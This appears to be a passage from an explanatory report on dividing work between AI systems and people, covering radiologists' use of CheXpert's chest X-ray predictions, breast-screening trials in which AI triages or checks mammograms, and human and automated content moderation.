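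Seeing CheXpert's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and CheXpert's by 18%, but it didn't bring the radiologists closer to the reference label on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the label by 4%. But the five specialists had also seen the history, so if it misled them, it probably misled the radiologists in the same direction.

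Seeing CheXpert's predictions had no average effect on radiologists' accuracy, but the effect varied with the prediction. Radiologists became more accurate when CheXpert put the probability of a finding below 20%, and less accurate when it put the probability between about 20% and 60%. Few X-rays had a prediction above 80%, so the effect there is unclear.

The predictions also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure without them, and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this could happen without AI, because after an extreme first reading of an X-ray, a second reading tends to be less extreme. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

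### Why accurate advice did harm

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log-odds after seeing the prediction = 0.26 × CheXpert's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

As in the rule for merging two judgements, CheXpert's evidence is its log-odds minus the log-odds before any evidence. The ideal weights for independent, calibrated sources are 1. The low weight of 0.26 on CheXpert's evidence is automation neglect, but neglect alone can't explain why advice did harm. A radiologist who gives full weight to their own evidence and too little to CheXpert's new evidence moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change becomes the one that perfect use of the evidence would recommend.

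Correlation neglect can lead radiologists to recommend unnecessary follow-up. Suppose 10% of patients have an opacity, and the radiologist and CheXpert both give a particular patient a 30% chance because they noticed the same faint patch. The correct probability is still 30%, but a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence takes it as further support for an opacity, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises to 40%. The median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss, which means recommending follow-up above 33%. That radiologist would therefore recommend follow-up at 40%, but not at the correct 30%.

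If the radiologist in this example had given full weight to both sources, they would have reached 62%. Automation neglect limits the damage from double counting, so a course that only taught radiologists to trust CheXpert more could make their assessments less accurate.

To test whether radiologists double-counted, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the strength of CheXpert's evidence in two ways. The first treated the evidence as independent of the radiologist's opinion. The second counted only what CheXpert added to that opinion, using a statistical model that predicted the reference label from CheXpert's predictions and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. The first calculation explained the radiologists' final answers much better.

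The two calculations also give different predictions of when advice helps. In the table, error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference label, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| CheXpert's evidence if treated as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with the prediction | Change if used perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
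| Right direction, too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Radiologists got worse in the last group, as expected from double counting, although using the same predictions perfectly would have made them better. Ordinary variation between two readings may also explain part of this pattern, because the unaided readings help define the groups.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the estimates after adjusting the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often the findings were present. The independent version still fitted best, but the weights on CheXpert and the radiologist's own opinion became almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The comparison of models was also not in the registered plan.

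### Dividing the X-rays

In the delegation calculation, each X-ray goes to CheXpert alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees CheXpert's prediction, depending only on CheXpert's predicted probability. A radiologist's reading costs about $10, roughly what the experiment paid, and CheXpert costs nothing. Nobody knows the right dollar cost of a missed finding, so Agarwal and colleagues tried values from $1 to $100,000 and counted a false alarm as half as costly as a miss. As in the ideal routing rule, a radiologist should read an X-ray only if the reading is expected to prevent more than $10 of harm.

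If a miss costs $100, a radiologist's reading has to prevent the equivalent of at least one miss per 10 X-rays to be worth $10. Radiologists rarely outperform CheXpert by that much, so CheXpert decides almost every case. If a miss costs $10,000, preventing one per 1,000 X-rays is enough. A missed pneumonia or tumour can easily cost far more than $100, so the results for higher costs are more relevant to a hospital.

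When a miss is costly enough, the best division has radiologists decide 51% of the X-rays, mostly without seeing CheXpert's prediction, and CheXpert decide the other 49%. Radiologists who read every X-ray unaided took 2.8 minutes on each and had a loss equivalent to 12.4 misses per 100. The best division reduces this loss and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per X-ray. These figures are for airspace opacity, and the pattern is similar for the other finding.

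Having a radiologist read an X-ray with CheXpert's prediction is rarely the best choice. On the X-rays where the predictions helped radiologists most, CheXpert alone did even better. Where CheXpert's predictions were uncertain, radiologists generally did better without them.

The answer would be very different if radiologists used the predictions perfectly. With a miss valued at $10,000, CheXpert would decide the 21% of X-rays where a radiologist's opinion wouldn't change the decision, and radiologists who had seen its prediction would decide the rest. Keeping radiologists and CheXpert separate is therefore a response to radiologists' mistakes in using the predictions, and better training could in principle make it unnecessary.

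### How far the calculation applies

The shares don't depend on the estimated weights, because the calculation uses the accuracy that Agarwal and colleagues measured under each condition. But no radiologist worked under the proposed division, and doing so might change how they read. Choosing whichever option did best in data from 324 patients also makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new patients.

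Treating findings one at a time probably exaggerates the savings. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for an opacity will also see the heart, so the hospital saves the $10 only if CheXpert can decide every finding on that X-ray. If CheXpert could decide each of two unrelated findings on 49% of X-rays, only about 24% of X-rays would need no radiologist, and real reports cover many more than two findings.

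Older research on whole X-rays found a much smaller share. HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation* describes a 2023 study in which a commercial tool could safely have reported up to 7.8% of chest X-rays by itself. The share was 11.6% among outpatients, who more often have normal X-rays, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

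Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis of the predictions' effects with other reference labels, such as other participants' opinions, or with only the cases on which the specialists were clear. However, all these labels are human opinions, and people can miss disease that an AI detects. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, about one per 2,400 X-rays.

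### Newer models

Chest X-ray models have improved a lot since 2019, and some now write full reports. *ReXVQA* (2025) compared models with three human readers on 200 X-rays. Google's MedGemma (2025) was 83.8% accurate, while the readers were 77.3%, 69.7% and 65.7% accurate. MedGemma's lead over the best reader was about 13 X-rays, which could be due to chance.

Written reports are a harder test because the model has to decide what to mention. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*. Nine radiologists rated its reports and the original human ones without knowing which were which, and found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the human ones. The AI reports more often left something out (12.7% compared with 8.0%), while errors within sentences were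 about equally common. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a larger comparison, in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

These error rates don't show how much the errors overlap, but some model errors would be easy to catch. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), Lingshu failed to report a large pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung) that the four other models described correctly. Either a second model or a radiologist could have caught this error.

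Other differences may come from thresholds. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), AI reports caught more of the abnormalities that needed referral than radiologists' reports did, but raised more false alarms.

Nobody seems to have repeated the delegation experiment with a current model. A more accurate model would probably handle a larger share of the X-rays, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking calculation. Radiologists are also losing the advantage of seeing information that the AI doesn't. MAIRA-X compares an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and its predecessor could already use previous reports, whereas CheXpert used neither.

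### When the AI writes the first draft

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies still test algorithms without radiologists. Those that include radiologists mostly report time savings and little or no gain in accuracy. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study in Munich in which five radiologists read 1,200 patients' X-rays with and without four commercial AI systems. Some radiologists became faster, but no system consistently improved accuracy, and some systems led to more false alarms. This agrees with the average result for CheXpert.

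AI-written drafts can save more time than a list of probabilities. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied 11,980 readings in live care. Radiologists who started from an AI draft finished their reports 15.5% faster, with no change in accuracy. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports a much larger saving, with the median time falling from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays.

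Such savings weaken the delegation result, which depends on radiologists taking equally long with and without the AI. That was reasonable for CheXpert, whose predictions slowed radiologists by about 4%. But radiologists in that experiment entered their answers with sliders, so the AI had no report to draft. At the experiment's wage of $3.60 a minute, a 32-second reading with a draft costs $1.92 and a two-minute reading without one costs $7.20. If a miss costs $1,000, reading without the draft is worth the extra $5.28 only if it prevents more than about five misses per 1,000 X-rays. Assisted radiologists could then be the best choice for many X-rays even if the draft made them slightly less accurate.

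Drafts may also help less experienced doctors write better reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two junior radiologists report on each of 296 patients, one with an AI draft and one without. The average quality score was 4.36 with the draft and 4.12 without it, and reporting took 18% less time with the draft. Different radiologists worked with and without drafts, so differences in skill may explain some of the gain. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* found that AI helped junior readers most, whereas experience made no reliable difference in the CheXpert experiment.

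### Separate roles or better assistance

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the CheXpert experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for giving radiologists and AI separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes the three arrangements they propose:

- The AI prepares the case, for example by collecting the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the X-ray.
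- The radiologist interprets the X-ray, and the AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital divides the cases, so that the AI handles some, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that dividing the cases was the most promising approach. He is a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

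The CheXpert experiment supports dividing the cases, though it gives little reason to have a person and an AI both work on the remaining ones. It didn't test the other two arrangements. Its finding that clinical history helps is a reason to let an AI collect the history, provided the AI doesn't omit or invent anything important.

A hospital can test part of a division of work before relying on it. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which an AI system sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal without affecting anyone's care. The trial covered 63,083 examinations at five British hospitals over 12 months, according to *The AI Bouncer at the X-Ray Club* (2026). A silent trial can show which abnormal X-rays the system would have cleared, but not how radiologists would behave if they were given only the rest.

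Routing might also improve if it used more than the AI's own confidence. *CheXthought* (2026) collected readings from 501 radiologists and used them to predict from an X-ray whether a human and an AI would disagree. Such predictions could identify X-rays that need a closer look, but not whether to believe the human or the AI.

The case for assistance is that assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI gives up the gain from combining their information. Training would have to teach radiologists which information the AI's prediction already reflects, as well as how accurate the AI is. The 50 examples in the experiment were evidently not enough, and immediate feedback didn't solve the problem for the fact-checkers. Longer experience may help more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* found that disagreement between radiologists and the embolism system fell sharply after hospitals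 introduced it and then levelled off. This could mean that radiologists learned when to trust the system, or that they stopped questioning it.

Legal responsibility is another argument for assistance. If an AI system alone clears an X-ray and misses a cancer, no radiologist has made the decision, so the hospital or the developer may be liable. The AI tools the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor instead of acting alone. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that independent bodies could certify how AI systems work in practice, while the FDA continues to oversee their safety. Most of the chest radiologists in the survey ReachMD describes didn't consider AI reports reliable enough to replace human ones.

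Fear of being sued could also change how radiologists use advice. For example, they might be willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did lower their probabilities when CheXpert gave a finding a very low probability, but these were past patients, and nobody could sue over a miss. In a real clinic, a radiologist who signs an AI draft is normally responsible for it. That protects the patient only if the radiologist has the time and a reason to look properly, and 12 seconds leaves little time to notice what the draft omitted.

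## Breast screening: trials that split mammograms between AI and radiologists

The CheXpert experiment's data favoured a particular division of cases between radiologists and AI, but no radiologist in the experiment worked under it. In several large breast screening studies, radiologists have shared real cases with AI, and the outcome measured was whether the women turned out to have cancer.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every few years. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women at 12 German screening sites, where radiologists recalled 42 per 1,000 for further tests. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, and if they disagree, a third radiologist or a meeting decides whether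 to recall the woman. The two radiologists make more than 300 readings for each cancer they find, and most of the scans are plainly normal. A programme can therefore drop many second readings and still have a radiologist look at every scan.

Breast screening also has more reliable reference labels than the chest X-ray experiment, which used specialists' opinions. A biopsy confirms each cancer found at screening, and doctors diagnose many of the missed ones before the next screening round, as interval cancers. The labels are still incomplete, because women who aren't recalled don't have a biopsy, and a slow-growing tumour can go unnoticed for years.

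### Four ways to share the readings

Researchers have tested four main arrangements, alone or in combination:

- The AI sets the number of readers. It gives every scan a risk score, then one radiologist reads the low-scoring scans and two read the high-scoring ones.
- The AI acts as the second reader, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. If it disagrees with the radiologist, another radiologist or a meeting decides.
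- The AI clears scans alone, which is routing in the strict sense. A scan that scores below a cut-off counts as normal and no radiologist sees it. Radiologists read the rest.
- The AI adds a check. Radiologists read every scan as usual, and if they clear one that the AI scores as suspicious, a radiologist looks again.

Researchers first tried such designs on past scans. Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated an approach they called decision referral, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and a radiologist reads the others. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives these results from a test on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans:

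| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI and the radiologist together did better than either alone, even though the AI did worse than the radiologist on both measures. The AI could have cleared 63% of the scans. But the study compared the combination with a single radiologist, whereas the German programme uses two.

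Google's CoDoC system (2023) uses past cases to estimate at which scores the AI is more likely than the clinician to be right, and defers to the clinician at other scores. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome, so a hospital could add it to an existing AI system without retraining that system. In a simulation on British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians.

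Simulations on past scans probably make AI look worse than it is. If the AI flags a cancer that both radiologists missed, it may count as a false alarm because the woman wasn't recalled at the time. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with about a million scans, most of them simulations. They found that reading with AI detected almost the same number of cancers as conventional reading (a ratio of 1.01). Designs in which the AI sorted the scans reduced recalls by 11%. The prospective studies, in which radiologists could recall women because of the AI, have mostly found more cancers with AI.

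### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a system called Transpara 1.7 scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or less, and two read each scan that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

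*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results from the next two years.

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
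| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already shown this reduction, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the increase in cancer detection was not yet statistically significant. In the full trial, 76 more cancers were detected in the AI group from 83 more recalls, so there were only 7 more false alarms.

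MASAI's main aim was to show that AI support wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20%, but it didn't establish that interval cancers fell.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Two large randomised groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Even if AI support had prevented no interval cancers, the 76 extra detections would have raised sensitivity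 to 78%.

Some of these cancers would have turned up at the next screening round, and finding them earlier may make treatment easier. Others might never have done any harm, and doctors call detecting such cancers overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never spread.

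MASAI also can't show which part of the arrangement helped. The AI both decided how many radiologists read each scan and marked where they should look. Using fewer readers wouldn't by itself find more cancers, so the increase must have come from the marks or from radiologists knowing that a scan had a high score.

### Clearing scans in Córdoba

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and let the AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) applied two methods to the scans of the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, Transpara cleared scans scored 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest (Bahl, 2026, *Breast Imaging in Focus*).

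The AI method reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and Bahl report that recall met the noninferiority criterion, but according to the trial's abstract it did not. Bahl also describes the increase as not statistically significant, which is wrong because the interval excludes zero.

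Clearing scans can't find cancers, so the higher detection rate must come from the AI support on the remaining scans. In an earlier simulation in Malmö, which Sossavi and colleagues include, the AI only cleared scans. It cleared about half of 14,772, and the rest kept their original double readings. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 scans, a loss of about six cancers, and recalls fell from 3.6% to 2.8%. In Córdoba, the AI support added more cancer detections and more recalls than the clearing removed.

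The effect depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from several X-rays, both stayed about the same while workload fell by 65.5%. A programme that uses tomosynthesis might avoid most of its readings without the extra recalls, though this result comes from only a subgroup of one trial.

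### PRAIM: a label and an alert

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the AI system, initiated the study, and some of the researchers work there. The system labelled 57% of scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, radiologists formed their own opinion before the system showed them anything. If they judged the scan normal, the system displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

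PRAIM was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans it had labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which left the comparison group with more suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that had a similar chance of being in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI | No AI | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
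|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

PRAIM's adjusted increase in detection was 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls rose or fell depending on the adjustment, so PRAIM is weaker evidence on recalls than the randomised MASAI trial.

PRAIM also shows why counting readings can exaggerate the time saved. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. In the AI group, scans labelled normal were 59% of the total but took about 46% of the reading time.

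### GEMINI: 17 arrangements for the same women

Screening centres have different priorities, and a trial can usually test only one or two arrangements. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 arrangements for the same 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. In this study, called GEMINI, two radiologists or other trained readers judged every scan as usual in 2023 while the AI system Mia 3 ran in the background. If Mia recommended a recall and the humans did not, senior readers reviewed the scan again. This extra check was the only use of the AI that affected patients. The researchers calculated the results of the other arrangements from the recorded opinions.

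| AI's role | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both clear the scan | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Extra check, and replaces the second reader if both clear the scan | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

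The researchers had chosen the last arrangement in advance as their main test. It uses the recalls avoided by one change to offset those added by the other. In this group, the second reader never found a cancer on a scan that the first reader and Mia had both cleared, so skipping the second reading of those scans would have prevented about 60 recalls without losing any known cancer.

The extra check required 1,345 reviews, led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading found. That is 122 reviews per extra cancer, but 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The 31% saving assumes that one person does each review, and it drops to 19% if three people do.

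The numbers are small, and readers might behave differently if they knew that no colleague would check their work. Mia also couldn't read 10% of the scans it received, because they fell outside its intended use, so the gains across all women would be smaller.

### Cancers that only one party found

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to a joint error table for cancers. Two radiologists and an AI system, Lunit's Insight MMG 1.1.6, judged the scans of 55,581 women separately, and a consensus meeting discussed every scan that any of them had flagged. The detection rates in the review by Sossavi and colleagues imply these numbers of cancers:

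| | AI flagged | AI did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one radiologist flagged** | 227 | 23 |
| **Neither radiologist flagged** | 19 | Unknown |

The two radiologists found 250 cancers, the AI 246, and all three together 269. One radiologist with the AI found 261, with a slightly lower recall rate than the two radiologists. These totals don't show whether pairing with the AI worked better because the AI was more accurate than a second radiologist or because its errors overlapped less with those of the first.

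The unknown cell includes the cancers that everyone missed. Researchers can estimate it by following women for longer and checking whether the AI flagged their earlier scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* did this for 115,973 mammograms from the British National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. Google's AI system flagged 25% of the interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara flagged about half. The share depends on the cut-off, since a system set to flag more scans will flag more of these cancers.

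A radiologist may dismiss an AI alert, so a cancer the AI flags can still be missed. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were for women who had cancer. In GEMINI, the scans for 4 of the 11 extra cancers had already gone to a third reader during routine reading, so at least one person had probably suspected each of these cancers, and the AI helped by getting the scan another look.

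PRAIM has the largest numbers on disagreements in both directions:

| Type of disagreement | Recalls | Cancers | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist clears the scan, then accepts the AI's alert | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |
| AI labels the scan normal, but radiologists recall the woman | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |

When radiologists overruled the AI's "normal" label, they were nearly always wrong, although they found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found through the alerts would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

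Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. But the calculation counts as missed only the cancers that radiologists found on those scans, and the label may have made them less careful. With the AI software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans labelled normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Without it, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. At the higher rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group instead of 20. The gap fits effort crowd-out, although chance or the way radiologists chose their scans could also explain it.

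### Recalls, unnecessary treatment and cost

A false-alarm recall causes anxiety and more tests, sometimes including a biopsy. Córdoba had about 7 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, GEMINI's extra check had 5, and MASAI had about 1. Ordinary double reading in Córdoba had 7.6 recalls per cancer, so the extra recalls there found cancer at about the usual rate. Whether the extra recalls are acceptable depends on how many of the extra cancers needed treatment.

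Overdiagnosis may be the more serious harm, because it can lead to unnecessary surgery. In PRAIM, in situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that increase could have been due to chance. The extra cancers in MASAI were mostly invasive, which is more encouraging.

The long-term cost-effectiveness of AI support is still unknown. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, lists it among the subjects for further study in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). In MASAI, AI support saved 0.92 readings per woman. If a reading takes a minute and costs $3.60, as in the CheXpert experiment, the saving is roughly $3.30 per woman. AI support would have to cost less than that per scan to pay for itself through reading time alone.

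Extra recalls use up some of the time saved. If double reading means two readings per woman, the Córdoba method saves about 1,270 readings per 1,000 women and adds 7 recalls. The method would probably still free a lot of radiologists' time, because each extra recall would have to take them about three hours to cancel the saving. The cost of treating the extra cancers, and any savings from treating them early, could matter much more than the readings saved or the recalls added.

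### Approval to work without a radiologist

In September 2026, Vara received the first European approval for an AI system that reports normal mammograms with no radiologist involved. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that at least one radiologist must still read every scan the system doesn't classify as clearly normal. The approval covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to MedTech Dive, Vara met this requirement with the help of a separate safety system that supervises its AI models.

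Constantin points out that radiologists read every scan in PRAIM, Vara's main study, so it did not test the approved arrangement. The Córdoba trial is closer to that arrangement, but it used a different company's AI. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the method immediately and acknowledges that some guidelines may not yet permit it.

Once nobody reads the scans that the AI clears, its mistakes are hard to notice. At the rates in PRAIM, a programme would have to audit between about 13,000 and 23,000 cleared scans to have a 95% chance of finding one missed cancer. Otherwise it has to wait for interval cancers, which can take years to appear. Changes in the AI's overall behaviour are easier to detect. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites without affecting patients, its scores differed so much from those in the earlier data that the researchers needed to adjust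 the cut-off. A programme can check each week what share of scans the AI clears, long before it knows which women have cancer.

In Britain, a radiologist will still read every scan for now. The country's EDITH trial, which began in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that it will run at 30 sites and test whether one radiologist with AI can replace two for some scans. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists. EDITH won't show whether it is safe to clear scans that no radiologist has read.

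## Content moderation: who reviews which posts

Whether a comment is hostile enough to remove depends on a platform's rules and on who interprets them, and no test can confirm the answer the way a biopsy can confirm breast cancer. Large platforms also receive far more posts than people could read, so they have to let software decide most of them.

### From upload to appeal

When someone publishes a post, software scores how likely it is to break each rule. Typically, the platform automatically removes posts with very high scores and leaves up those with very low ones. Posts in between join a queue for human moderators, along with some that users have reported. If the platform removes a post, the author can usually appeal for another review.

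Platforms vary this pattern. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, describes OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers. Its AI system either publishes a comment and sends it to a moderator to check, or holds it until a moderator approves it. Bluesky, a social network, divides the work by type of rule. Software labels pornography and graphic images, while people label rudeness, intolerance and threats, according to Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

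Automatic removal is difficult because most posts are harmless. Majumdar and colleagues judged that only 27 of 1,000 random Bluesky posts broke the rules. If software caught 90% of such posts and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would flag about 24 harmful posts and 49 harmless ones, so two thirds of the flagged posts should stay up. The platform needs either a much higher cut-off for flagging posts or people to check the flagged ones.

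The number of moderators needed depends on the language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a queue that ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they got in their first ten minutes. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar effect. In every language, full automation would have either removed many harmless tweets or missed a substantial share of the hateful ones, but the software was still good enough to rank tweets for human review.

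A late review prevents little harm, as in the congested-queue model. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the posts studied, more than 80% of those with Bluesky labels for rudeness, intolerance or threats had waited at least a day for the label.

People who break a platform's rules also adapt to its moderation. Once a platform starts blocking an advertisement for illegal drugs, the sellers reword it, and the platform's records of who judges such posts well become less useful. Meta (2026) considers scams and drug sales better suited to AI because the tactics change constantly, although people might seem better at handling new tactics.

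Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000, by Majumdar and colleagues' count. Platforms also rewrite their policies, so a post that was correctly removed last year may now be allowed, which would make its old reference label wrong.

### Professional reviewers and older models

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from unsuitable videos. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services. The 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and covered three subjects: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

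They scored each party by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged videos that really belong in the category. Recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of videos in the category that the reviewer or model flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that flagged every video would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.55, because 55% of the videos belonged in their category. Its F1 would be 0.71.

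| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost of 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (2025) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Human review cost about 40 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, the cheapest model, and 17 and 35 times as much as the two models with the best F1 scores. All these models are now out of date.

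The human score is probably too generous. The reviewers set most of the labels, and a senior colleague checked a sample of their work. The reviewers' score reflects how often that colleague agreed with them, while the models had to match the labels. If a reviewer made a mistake that nobody checked, a model that judged the video correctly would have lost credit.

Levi and colleagues give examples of errors that only the models or only the human reviewers made, but don't count them. All six models wrongly flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two of them made the same mistake with a video about a "grass dealer", which was a lawn-care company. A human reviewer cleared a video featuring Dexter, a fictional serial killer, while every model correctly classified it under death and injury.

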